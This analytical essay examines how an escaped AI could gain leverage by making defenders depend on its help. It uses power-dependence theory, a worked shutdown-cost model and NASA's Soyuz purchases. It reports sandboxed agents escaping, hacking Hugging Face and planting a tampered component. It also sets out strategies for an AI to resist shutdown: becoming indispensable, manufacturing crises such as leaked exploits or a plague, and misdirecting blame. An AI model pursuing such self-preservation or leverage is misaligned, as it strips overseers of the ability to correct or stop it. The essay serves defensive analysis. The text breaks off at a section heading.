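# Strategic Dependence on a Hostile AI's Help

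## What it means to depend on an escaped AI

An escaped AI is an AI system running outside the control of the people responsible for it. It could break into computers, copy itself and resist removal, as people usually imagine, but it could also make itself useful. If it had strong technical skills, it might offer a hospital network a repair for a flaw that criminals are exploiting, or run part of a power grid better than the grid's owners can, and this help might be perfectly sound. Strategic dependence begins when the people trying to remove the AI need its help so much that switching it off would do them more harm than they are willing to accept.

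The defenders are the governments, companies and engineers trying to contain the AI and keep essential services running. The AI is hostile if it acts on aims that conflict with theirs, even if it feels no hatred and is behaving helpfully at the moment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that continued operation or extra resources can be useful for almost any goal, though whether a given system pursues them depends on the system and its constraints. An AI that did pursue continued operation would have a reason to be helpful if its help made defenders slower to stop it.

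### Escape and containment

Policy writers more often speak of "loss of control", usually meaning something worse than escape. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes its definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An escaped AI may not meet this definition, because its operators might still be able to stop it right away and lose almost nothing. Dependence on the AI is one way that stopping it can come to involve a large loss.

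Containment means stopping an escaped AI from spreading or acting freely, before anyone removes it for good. Gruetzemacher treats removal, which he calls threat neutralization, as a separate, later step. Containment targets what an AI needs to run at scale, which he lists as data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Removal may be harder, because a contained system might have left dormant copies on scattered devices or might try to persuade people to release it. If defenders lift the containment measures too early, they have to start over. The AI may therefore be contained but still running and able to communicate for a long time, while the defenders have much other work to do.

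Containing an escaped AI can also cause harm. At the mild end of Gruetzemacher's scale, defenders watch the system more closely and isolate particular machines. Further up, they separate networks and deny the AI computing power. At the top, they shut down electricity and production, accepting catastrophic damage to avert something worse. He warns that losing digital infrastructure could set off a collapse in supply chains, and that losing power could reach life-support equipment. No real incident has tested this scale, but it shows why defenders might want the AI's help. They would be short of time and skilled people, and services would be failing partly because of their own measures. The AI might know exactly which flaws it had used and might write repairs faster than anyone else, so accepting its help could look like the least bad option.

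### The July 2026 incident

AI agents have already escaped from a test environment, in an incident OpenAI described in a technical report in August 2026. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. The models ran in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off, as agents that could use software tools and act over many steps. From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter its production systems, where they took administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July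 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July.

The escape was limited. The agents' actions reached well beyond the test environment, but the models themselves kept running as OpenAI workloads, so OpenAI could end the incident by shutting those workloads down and locking away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had done most of that by 25 July. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described the next step, in which an AI finds outside hardware to run on and nobody can unplug it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, replied in the same article that today's strongest models need massive data centres and that very few places in the world could host them.

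Others object to calling the agents rogue. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the episode negligence, and Vishal Misra of Columbia University said the agents had done what their training rewarded. Both may well be right, but the agents still count as escaped because the term concerns who controls a system, whatever its goals. The objection is stronger against calling the agents hostile. They were trying to get test answers, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they tried to stay switched on by being useful to anyone. That account is also largely the company's own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July.

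The people who responded to the intrusion at Hugging Face relied heavily on AI. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorting through security alerts first flagged the intrusion. The responders then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. That took hours, where the company would normally have expected days.

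Hugging Face's responders first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the work. Analysing an attack means submitting real attack commands, and the guardrails, in the company's words, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its first public statement that Hugging Face was already using open-source models for its forensic work when the two companies made contact.

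OpenAI's own first response looks more conventional. A monitoring tool raised the alarm, and responders then terminated processes, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding machines. OpenAI names no AI tool in that part of its account. Later it used its own models to search its systems for weaknesses, and it gave Hugging Face access to its models for strengthening defences. All of these tools were controlled by a company that could be held accountable for them, and none of the help came from the escaped agents.

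### Poisoned help and working help

If the agents had offered help, most security engineers would have first suspected sabotage. A repair might close one security hole and open another, or a tool might contain a back door, a hidden way in for whoever built it. Agents did something similar in the July incident when they replaced a trusted component in an internal OpenAI software store with their own, so that anyone who later requested the trusted component could have received the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ever ran it. The agents were again trying to pass the test, not posing as helpers, but they showed that an AI can put a tampered component where people expect a sound one.

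The other danger is that the help works as promised. Defenders install the repair, the attacks stop, and they give the AI the next problem. After some months, they rely on its continued work for a good deal of their defence. Inspection can protect them from sabotage, because engineers who find a back door have good reason to remove it. But it doesn't prevent dependence and may even increase it, since engineers who confirm that a repair is sound have a reason to ask for another.

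Consider a dental practice whose bookings and billing run on a program that one contractor wrote and maintains. The program would harm the practice if it secretly diverted payments to the contractor. But suppose the program is excellent and the contractor honest. The practice gives up its paper diary, the receptionist who understood the old system retires, and one day the contractor asks for three times the fee. The practice will probably pay, at least for a while, because the program is good and switching to another would mean three months of confusion and lost appointments.

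The contractor could hurt the practice by no longer answering the phone, or by logging in and wiping the patient list. These threats call for different precautions. The first is withdrawal, which means stopping the help. It requires no access to the practice's computers, but it only works if the help must be ongoing, such as maintenance, updates or a service the supplier runs. A finished repair that needs no upkeep cannot be withdrawn. The second is sabotage, which means actively damaging what was supplied, and it does require access.

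Defenders who fear that an escaped AI will sabotage the systems it has built will want to cut it off from them. But cutting the AI off, or shutting it down, also ends its maintenance of those systems, so the defenders suffer the same loss as if it had withdrawn its help. This is true even if the AI makes no threats.

Gruetzemacher's framework has no obvious category for this case. He separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, from accidental loss of control. He counts overdependence as accidental, with people relying on AI systems for so long that they lose skills or control over infrastructure, or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. A hostile AI that made itself needed would be causing that condition deliberately. He does allow that the categories can overlap in complex cases. The overlap matters in practice because he recommends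 planned escalation against an adversary and automatic circuit-breakers against accidents, and it is hard to use a circuit-breaker on a system that a hospital needs to keep running.

### Where the power comes from

Social scientists worked out the logic of this long before anyone had an AI to worry about. The American sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard account in "Power-Dependence Relations" (1962). Power, for Emerson, is a property of a relationship and not of a person. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A, or in his notation

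$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

and B's dependence has two sources. It rises with how much B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and it falls with how easily B can reach those goals some other way. Need without scarcity gives A nothing. Everyone needs bread, and a baker in a town full of bakers has no hold over anyone.

Hugging Face's trouble with the commercial models fits the formula. The responders badly needed a capable model, and suppliers they had counted on would not serve them. The refusal could have been crippling, but the investigation continued because the company had an alternative it could run itself. Hugging Face therefore advised others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

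In Emerson's account, power is a potential that can exist before anyone makes a demand, so an escaped AI that has asked for nothing may still hold a great deal of it. Emerson also treats dependence as mutual. An AI needs electricity, hardware and network access, which Gruetzemacher would have defenders target, and defenders have power over the AI as long as they control the supply. In Aguirre's scenario, the AI runs on hardware that nobody supervises, which in Emerson's terms means it has found alternatives to what defenders control. It is dangerous for an AI to gain such alternatives while defenders are running out of substitutes for its help.

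The economist Albert Hirschman had reached a similar view of states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study prompted largely by Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe during the 1930s. He argued that trade gives a country political influence through the power to interrupt it. If a country would lose little by stopping trade and its partner would lose a lot, it has influence over that partner even while trade continues normally. That influence grows with how much the partner gains from the trade and with how long and painful it would be to find other markets or suppliers. Generous terms can therefore build more influence than harsh ones. Hirschman also saw that trade creates groups in the weaker country, especially exporters, who have an interest in keeping the stronger country content and will argue for doing so. A hospital whose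 systems an escaped AI had rescued might likewise sincerely argue against shutting the AI down.

Emerson and Hirschman wrote about people and states, so applying their work to an AI is an argument by analogy, though little of their reasoning depends on what kind of thing the supplier is. Dependence on an escaped AI can be defined as a situation where losing its cooperation would cause serious losses that defenders could not quickly recover from. The AI's leverage is the concessions it can obtain because they fear those losses. Much depends on how quickly defenders could find a substitute, and substitutes can disappear without anyone intending it, for instance when engineers fall out of practice or when nobody understands the AI's repair well enough to change it.

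People can use an AI heavily without depending on it. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about handing decisions to AI in general, since people may keep real decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A defender who uses an AI's repair every day but could replace it within days has given up very little control.

### Whether it has happened

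No escaped AI is publicly known to have gained leverage by helping people. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* describes several incidents from 2026. Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during a badly configured test, a Gemini model got into three companies partly by guessing passwords, and an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. In November, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported that an OpenAI agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email, though it never ran them. These were break-ins and unauthorised acts, and nobody came to need the AI in any of them. Any account of leverage through help therefore rests on theory and scenarios, on how people use ordinary AI tools, and on human suppliers who became hard to replace.

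It is less clear how reassuring the empty record should be. Incidents usually come to light because an alarm goes off or a victim complains, and a repair that works would prompt neither. The agents in the July incident also had little chance to become indispensable. OpenAI took its first containment measures twelve days after they reached the internet, and their work during that time was of no use to the people who had to shut them down.

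## How useful help raises the cost of shutting the AI down

Defenders deciding whether to shut an escaped AI down have to weigh the harm it would go on to do against the disruption of the shutdown and the loss of its help. They will shut it down only if

$$H > S + L \times T + R$$

H is the harm they avoid. S is the direct cost of the shutdown, such as the damage from cutting networks to get at the AI. L is what they lose each month without the function the AI supplied, and T is the replacement time, the number of months before something else does the job. R is the cost of that replacement. The right side is the shutdown cost.

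If the AI has never helped anyone, L, T and R are all zero and defenders only have to decide whether H is larger than S, which is usually easy for a dangerous system. Useful help raises L, T and R without making the AI any less dangerous, so the right-hand side can grow larger than H even if H stays the same. Emerson and Hirschman described the same pressure among people and states, and the inequality only breaks it into separate terms.

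### How reliance raises the loss, the delay and the bill

Suppose a hospital lets an escaped AI defend its computers against criminals. Losing the AI in the first week would return the hospital to where it was the week before, under attack but coping. A year later, the hospital may have put its pharmacy and infusion pumps online, which it would not have risked with a weaker defence. L is then larger than the AI's original benefit, because the hospital has more to lose than it did before the AI arrived.

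T grows less noticeably. Some of the security staff take other jobs, and the rest get out of practice. The AI changes the software so often that the manuals are out of date. A rival supplier that might have stepped in closes for lack of customers. R rises for much the same reasons, since there is more to rebuild and fewer people can rebuild it.

An escaped AI may also be helping many organisations at once. A hospital that loses its contractor can hire another, but if a thousand hospitals lose the same AI on the same day, they all compete for the same engineers, and both T and R go up for everyone.

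T starts on the day the help stops, no matter when work on the replacement began. Defenders who build a substitute while the AI is still working can bring T close to zero, but they still incur R. Defenders can estimate L and T with a withdrawal drill, a planned test in which they temporarily switch the help off.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. An escaped AI will do 100 units of harm if it stays on for good, but only 5 of those in the first six months. Shutting it down today would cause 20 units of harm. But the defenders are in an emergency, and the AI offers help worth 40 units to them over those six months.

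If they refuse the help and shut the AI down, they pay 20 and avoid the 100. Their total is −20.

If they accept and make no preparations, then after six months L is 10, T is 9 and R is 10. Shutting the AI down would now cost 20 + 10 × 9 + 10 = 120, while the harm still to come is 95, so they leave it on. They gain 40 from its help and suffer 100 of harm in total, for a net result of −60. Leaving the AI on was the smaller loss at month six. Their mistake was at the start, when they compared the 40 of help with only the first 5 of harm and left out the 95 that would follow.

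They could instead spend 5 at the start on preparation, perhaps by keeping a trained team and a half-built substitute, so that T is only one month. Shutdown then costs 20 + 10 + 10 = 40, well under 95, so they shut the AI down. Their net result is 40 of help minus 5 of early harm, 5 of preparation and 40 of shutdown cost, or −10.

| Choice | Shutdown cost | Harm that shutdown would avoid | What happens | Total |
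|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and shut down now | 20 | 100 | AI goes off | −20 |
| Accept without preparing | 120 | 95 | AI stays on | −60 |
| Accept and prepare | 40 | 95 | AI goes off after six months | −10 |

Preparation makes accepting the best of these choices, but only just. The direct cost of 20 drops out of the comparison with refusing, because prepared defenders pay it either way. Accepting wins only if the help is worth more than everything it adds, namely the early harm, the preparation, the months of loss and the replacement:

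$$40 > 5 + 5 + 10T + 10$$

So T has to be under 2 months. If T turns out to be 4 months, the defenders will still shut the AI down, since they lose 70 by doing so, which is less than 95. But they will finish at −40, which is worse than if they had refused. Above 6.5 months, shutdown is no longer worthwhile because the loss from it exceeds the remaining 95.

Unprepared defenders who check their position halfway through the six months may find it comfortable. If L, T and R rise linearly from zero to their six-month values, the cost of shutdown after three months is 47.5, about half of the remaining harm. After five months the cost is about 91 and the remaining harm is nearly 96. Early in the sixth month, the cost exceeds the remaining harm. The loss term multiplies L by T, so it quadruples when both double, and most of its increase comes late.

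### What the arithmetic leaves out

The defenders would not have the exact numbers in the example. H is a guess about the AI's intentions and abilities. The 100 might stand for a one-in-ten chance of a disaster with a harm of 1,000. If the defenders decide after six months of good behaviour that the chance is only one in twenty, the remaining harm drops from 95 to 47.5, and shutdown stops being worthwhile once T exceeds 1.75 months. But they may have learned very little in those six months, because a hostile AI that was waiting might behave as well as a harmless one would.

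They can also be wrong about T. If their preparation fails and T turns out to be 9 months after all, they leave the AI on and end at −65, having wasted the 5 on preparation. Accepting beats the certain −20 from refusing only if preparation succeeds more than about 82% of the time. Few organisations could honestly claim that success rate for a substitute they had never run.

If an escaped AI might kill everyone, H is so large that no hospital's losses could outweigh it, which matters in the dispute over whether to accept such help at all. But the people who decide whether to shut the AI down act on the H they believe in. L would fall on their own patients this month, whereas H is a disputed forecast about the whole world, so they may leave the AI on even when the true value of H is high enough to justify shutting it down.

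The example also assumes that the AI never asks for anything. By month six, the unprepared defenders would lose 25 more by shutting it down than by leaving it on, which gives the AI leverage. If it demanded more computing power or looser containment, they would do better to agree as long as agreeing lowered their total by less than 25. Their total could fall from −60 to nearly −85. If the concession made the AI harder to replace, its next demand could be larger.

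Sabotage during the shutdown would add another term to the right-hand side. The prepared defenders would lose 40 by shutting the AI down and suffer 95 of harm by leaving it on. Even with a short replacement time, they would leave it on if they expected it to do more than 55 of damage during the shutdown.

Perhaps the biggest simplification is to assume that the AI can't change T. A hostile AI benefits from every month added to T, and it writes much of the software that determines T. It could write code that nobody else can follow, or work so cheaply and well that no one will pay for a substitute. If it learned about the defenders' preparations, it could also try to push T back above 6.5.

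### Hold-up

Economists call it hold-up when a supplier with this kind of advantage demands better terms after the buyer has made commitments that are costly to reverse. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains it with the example of a printing press.

A publisher rents the press, already installed, for $5,500 a day. Running it costs the owner $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The owner therefore earns $3,000 a day more than it takes to keep the press where it is, a surplus economists call a quasi-rent. A second publisher at the same site would pay $3,500 a day. The first publisher can find an excuse to cut the fee almost to that amount, and the owner, who has no better offer, will accept. The first publisher can therefore take up to $2,000 of the daily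 surplus, or up to the full $3,000 if there were no second publisher.

In this example the buyer exploits the supplier, but the press owner can also exploit the publisher if the publisher can't quickly get another press. Klein and colleagues suggest that this may be the more realistic version. The owner claims breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs and asks for more than $5,500, and the publisher can hardly prove otherwise. A clear contract may not help, because the owner can threaten to remove the press, and the publisher would suffer that loss long before a court could act.

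Competition at the start does not prevent this. A publisher may have a dozen presses to choose from before signing and only one the night before an edition. The economist Oliver Williamson, on whose *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) Klein and colleagues draw, called the resulting behaviour "ex post small numbers opportunism", meaning that one side exploits the shortage of other possible partners after the deal. Joskow (2010) writes in *Vertical Integration* that Williamson's approach rests on incomplete contracts, assets suited to one relationship, imperfect information and the incentive to exploit these conditions. A bargain with an escaped AI would have all of these problems, with no court to appeal to.

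How long the buyer can wait matters a great deal. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not. A book can come out a few weeks late, and its publisher can use a press anywhere in the country. In the inequality, the book publisher has a small L and can wait out a long T. A hospital is much more like the newspaper publisher, because it can't safely go weeks without defences against intruders.

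Klein and colleagues are most interested in the remedy of owning the press, and defenders might try something similar by insisting on the AI's source code and running it on their own machines. But the same article describes a case where ownership fails. If only one employee knows how to maintain a machine, that employee can still cheat its owner, because the owner has not acquired the employee's skill, which is the asset that matters. Defenders have the same problem if they hold code that only the AI can maintain.

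Buyers can also threaten to take their future business elsewhere, and this is the best reason to expect moderate demands from an AI. If it demanded too much, defenders would start building a substitute. An AI that wanted to keep running might therefore ask for little and be pleasant to work with. That would be some comfort to a publisher, who only wants a fair price, but less to defenders, because a hostile AI may need more time from them above all else.

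A publisher who fears hold-up may keep standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth having. Klein and colleagues count this as waste, which it is when both sides are honest. In the worked example, the prepared defenders spent 5 on the same kind of backup.

The historical evidence for hold-up is less clear than the theory. Economists long relied on General Motors' dealings with Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, as an example, but researchers who later studied the company records dispute the standard account. NASA's purchases of seats on Russian spacecraft are a more recent test, and the prices are published.

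### What NASA paid for Soyuz seats

NASA retired its Space Shuttle in July 2011. For the next nine years, only Russia's Soyuz capsule could carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The prices below, except those for 2017 and 2018, come from an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Efforts to Maximize Research on the International Space Station* (2013). The 2017 price comes from Clark (2014), *NASA's latest Soyuz seat procurement may be its last*, and the 2018 price comes from the Inspector General's later audit, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016).

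| Launch | Price per seat (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 22 |
| 2010 | 25 |
| First half of 2011 | 28 |
| Second half of 2011 | 43 |
| 2014 | 55.6 |
| 2015 | 60 |
| 2016 | 71 |
| 2017 | 76.3 |
| 2018 | 82 |

By July 2019, NASA had bought 70 seats for about $3.9 billion, paying up to $86 million for one, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019).

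The price of a Soyuz seat rose slowly while the Shuttle was flying, jumped by more than half for launches after it retired, and kept rising while NASA had no alternative. This pattern is consistent with hold-up, but the auditors attributed the jump to Russia having to modernise its factories to supply the extra seats NASA needed without the Shuttle. A NASA spokesman said much the same in The Moscow Times' *Cost of U.S. Astronauts' Ride on Russian Rockets Soars*. Because retiring the Shuttle gave Russia a monopoly and a bigger order at the same time, the prices alone cannot show how much of the increase was profit and how much was cost.

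Inflation is another explanation. Clark reported that Mike Suffredini, who managed the station programme for NASA, called the original price very fair and attributed all later increases to Russian inflation. Inflation explains the steady climb after 2011 better than the jump within 2011. The jump is hard to interpret, though, because NASA bought seats about three years ahead, so a low price in early 2011 may reflect an older deal that Russia would not have repeated.

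Russia also seems to have asked for less than it could have got. In 2010, when NASA planned to retire the Shuttle by the end of the year, Russia sold it seats for 2013 and 2014 at $55.8 million each, 9% more than before. Aviation Week's *Russia Sets 9 Percent Hike In Soyuz Seat Price For NASA* called this increase surprisingly small for a supplier about to have a monopoly. NASA was spending $3 to $4 billion a year on the station, and the 2019 audit warned that if the American side's crew fell from three to one, that astronaut would have little time for anything except keeping the station running. Compared with that loss, six seats at $82 million each, or about $490 million in total, were cheap. Russia may have held back because it needed NASA's money and the American half of the station, which is the kind of mutual dependence Emerson described.

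Russia also didn't break a contract, unlike the press owner. It negotiated a new price for each batch of seats, and NASA could see the increases coming. The case is fairly weak evidence of hold-up in the strict sense, but much better evidence of how long it takes to replace a supplier.

NASA began paying American companies to develop crew vehicles in 2010 and hoped to fly on them by 2015, but SpaceX was not certified until 2020. Some of the delay was technical, since both SpaceX and Boeing struggled with parachutes and engines, and some of it came from underfunding. NASA asked Congress for $850 million for 2012 and $830 million for 2013, and received $406 million and $489 million. The 2016 audit, as quoted in Business Insider's *Russia is squeezing NASA for more than $3.3 billion*, estimated that a replacement on the original schedule would have saved close to $1 billion in Soyuz payments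 for 2017 and 2018. The cost of relying on Soyuz rose while Congress was saving money on the replacement. Soyuz's continued safe flights may have made the replacement seem less urgent, though the auditors do not say so.

The terms changed once NASA had another way to send astronauts into orbit. In 2021 it got a Soyuz seat through the company Axiom Space in exchange for a seat on a later American flight, according to NASA's *Mission Specialist Assigned to Crew-6 Space Station Mission* (2022). In 2022 the two countries' space agencies agreed to swap seats with no exchange of funds, according to SpaceRef. NASA still gives up a seat of its own, but it no longer pays Russia $80 million for each astronaut. The theory would predict this change, which is some evidence that part of the earlier price was due to NASA having no alternative.

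NASA has since come to rely heavily on SpaceX. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA's Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation* warns of dependence on a single launch provider, since even a competitor's cargo ship currently flies on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Boeing's Starliner capsule is still not certified to carry crews. NASA has already spent an extra $17 million to move SpaceX flights forward in its place, according to the same office's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. A buyer that has only one replacement for a supplier soon becomes dependent on the replacement.

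### Needs that the supplier creates

A supplier can also help create the need it meets, which did not happen in the worked example or the Soyuz case. NASA's dealings with Boeing, as the 2019 audit describes them, are a mild and probably innocent example. Boeing had a fixed-price contract for six crewed missions. It then fell 13 months behind on an important review, and NASA began to fear an 18-month gap in flights. To cover the gap, and to keep Boeing in the programme as a second supplier, NASA agreed to pay it $287.2 million above the fixed prices for four missions.

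Boeing had also been asking for higher prices, so it gained from a problem that its own delay had helped cause. The auditors do not accuse it of delaying on purpose. They concluded that the risk of a gap had been minimal and the extra payment unnecessary, and they noted that NASA never gave SpaceX a chance to propose a solution. NASA paid because it believed it had a need, without checking very hard whether the need was real or whether someone else could meet it.

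A hostile AI could create this kind of dependence deliberately. The best-known portrayal is the fictional story of Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Sable escapes from the company that built it and secretly causes a plague, and people come to need cures that only AI can design. This gives them an urgent reason to keep AI running and to give it more computing power. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video version of the story, points out that the pandemic in the book comes in several waves. Several waves would help keep people dependent on AI, because a single cure for a single outbreak would end the need.

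Sable's method would raise most of the terms on the right-hand side of the inequality at once. L becomes the number of people who die each month without treatment. T becomes the time human researchers would need to design the cures themselves, which might be longer than the patients have to live. The AI does not have to threaten anyone, because the disease already puts the patients' lives at risk.

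Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a prediction. On the book's website, in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they write that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would most likely use a channel nobody can anticipate today. They argue that screening orders for dangerous DNA or hardening the internet would therefore achieve little, and that the realistic time to stop such a system is before anyone creates it. If they are right, the inequality is of little use against a superintelligence, because defenders would never get to make the choice it describes. It applies to weaker systems, which people can still switch off if they accept the losses. AI in Context notes that the book gives Sable some abilities that the strongest models lacked when the video was made but might plausibly gain within a few years. The story shows that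 the strategy is coherent, but it is no evidence that any AI has tried it or could carry it out.

The same strategy could work without a plague. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown flaw. An AI with a private stock of such flaws could leak them to criminals one at a time, then offer the repair for each. The attacks would be real and the repairs would work, so the defenders would see a run of bad luck in which only the AI was helping them.

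They would then get the inequality wrong, and always in the AI's favour. For the unprepared defenders, L was 10. Suppose 6 of that comes from attacks that the AI arranges and that would end with it. Their true monthly loss after a shutdown would be 4, and the shutdown cost would be 20 + 4 × 9 + 10 = 66, well below 95, so they should switch the AI off. But they don't know the AI is behind the attacks, so they still calculate 120 and leave it on. A plague would be worse, because the virus would keep spreading after the AI was gone and L really would be 10.

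Finding out who is behind the attacks would therefore lower the defenders' estimate of the shutdown cost by 54, even without any work on a replacement. Identifying the attacker may be hard, though. After the July break-in at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to trace it to its own models. Defenders who already relied on an escaped AI for their security might well ask it to investigate, and it would have a strong reason to blame someone else.

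## Sorting offers of help by the dependence they create

An escaped AI that is good at finding security flaws could give a hospital a list of them, or it could run the hospital's defences itself. Either might stop the same attack this week, but a year later a hospital that let the AI run its defences would find it much harder to manage without the AI than one that only took the list. Defenders can predict much of this difference before they accept any help by working out what the help needs in order to keep working.

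### Five kinds of help

Information is help that defenders only have to read, such as a list of vulnerabilities. A one-off fix, such as a software patch, changes a system once. A tool is a program, such as a scanner, that defenders run on their own machines. A service is work that the AI keeps doing, such as watching a network for intruders. Infrastructure is a system that the AI controls and other systems run on, such as a data centre or a hospital's whole network.

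To classify an offer, engineers should write down what would be running the day after they accepted it, on whose machines, and what it would need to contact. They shouldn't go by the AI's own label. A "patch" that sends every suspicious file to the AI for an opinion is really a service. If the offer is a bundle, they should classify each part separately, since they may be able to take the list and leave the rest. They then answer four questions about each part. These are the usual answers:

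| Kind of help | Does it still work once the AI is gone? | Can defenders check it? | Does it need updates? | Who holds the keys and credentials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, while it stays current | Mostly, though they can't see what the AI left out | Only if the facts change | Defenders |
| One-off fix | Yes | Often, if they have the source code | When the software around it changes | Defenders |
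| Tool the defenders run | Yes, unless it has to contact the AI | Partly, since there is more code to read | Usually | Defenders, if they install it and create its accounts |
| Service the AI runs | No | Only the results | Constantly, and the AI makes them | The AI, often including some of the defenders' own |
| Infrastructure the AI controls | Perhaps for a while, if nothing breaks | Very little | Constantly | The AI |

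The answers help defenders estimate the terms of the shutdown inequality. They also show whether the AI would have the access it needs for sabotage, since whoever holds the administrator passwords can lock everyone else out.

Dependence usually increases down the table because the AI does more of the work. A security team that receives a list of flaws still has to test and fix them, so it stays in practice. A team that hands over its monitoring may no longer do either. Infrastructure adds to the dependence because the hospital builds other systems on it. If the AI runs the network, the pharmacy, laboratory and telephones all depend on the AI, even if their own software came from somewhere else.

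Information can still create dependence if it goes stale, and security information now does so quickly. In The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, Reuters reported that AI had helped to double the number of flaws found year on year, and that AI models could turn a flaw into a working attack within hours, which used to take a skilled person weeks or months. Google's threat researchers, cited in IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, found that disclosures of flaws doubled between January and July 2026. A hospital that needs a new list of flaws every week is relying on a service, even though each list is only information.

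It is less clear how much the hospital would suffer if the lists stopped. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, argued in the same Reuters report that AI tends to find exotic bugs that attackers would have trouble using.

A one-off fix can also create more dependence than an ongoing service. If nobody understands the AI's patch to a drug-dispensing system, the hospital may need the AI again whenever that system changes. But if the AI only filters the hospital's spam, the hospital could replace it within days, because many companies sell spam filters. This is Emerson's point about alternatives, so engineers should also ask who else could do the work and how soon.

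### The same protection in three forms

*Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) reports Google's claim that its Gemini 4 Argon model found a flaw exposing sensitive data in software that hospitals use worldwide. Google controls that model and can be held responsible for it. Suppose instead that an escaped AI tells a hospital network it has found many such flaws. It offers to list the flaws, write patches for them, or filter the network's traffic live to block attacks.

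The list creates the least dependence and the most work. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a recent test by the security company Forescout that shows how much work. Its researchers built a system around Claude models and ran it on ten pieces of networking software found in medical and industrial devices, among others. The system produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates, and the researchers confirmed 99 of them as real. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the checking about 80. Without source code, which hospitals lack for much of their software, the automated inspection took roughly twice as long and cost about six times as much.

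Checking a list of flaws shows whether each entry is real, but not what is missing. Forescout's system rediscovered only 33 of the 82 known flaws that the researchers used for comparison. Even an honest AI's list may therefore have large gaps, and a hostile AI could leave out the flaws it wanted to keep for itself.

The hospital should also insist on enough detail to reproduce each flaw. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners used an AI model to search important software for flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. A hospital has far less reason to trust an escaped AI than those people had to trust Anthropic.

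Someone then has to fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than ten thousand serious flaws and said that verifying, disclosing and patching them now limited progress. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the project had disclosed 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked for the reports to come more slowly. A hospital that took only the list of flaws might spend weeks knowing about flaws it could not fix.

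Finished patches would remove much of that delay, though the hospital would still have to find every machine that needed one. Oracle quickly released a fix for its programming language Java after the American government warned of a critical flaw in it. UA.News' *US hospitals update Java over critical vulnerability* reported that hospital teams still had to scan their networks, medical devices and internet-facing applications for vulnerable copies.

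The AI's patches would keep working after it was gone. But when a supplier updated the underlying software and a patch no longer fitted, someone would have to understand the patch well enough to adapt it. Taking over code like that is a large job, but it is easier if the hospital asks at the start for the source code, a plain explanation, and a test that fails without the patch and passes with it.

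The live filter is the most tempting form of help because it could protect the whole network in a day without anyone touching a device. It could also cover machines that nobody can patch, such as the products in Forescout's study that no longer have a vendor to fix them. In *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Zorz (2026) interviewed the KU Leuven researcher Davy Preuveneers about protecting such devices, and a filter is one way to change what surrounds them.

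But the filter works only while the AI maintains it. The AI would update it constantly, and the hospital would see what the filter blocked without necessarily knowing why. The AI would probably also need the hospital's keys to inspect encrypted traffic. It could then block anything it chose, including the messages engineers would send to cut it off. Meanwhile, staff would have less reason to fix the underlying flaws while the filter was working. Unfixed flaws would accumulate, so the hospital would be more exposed when it switched the AI off than when it accepted the AI's help.

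### Asking for the least binding form

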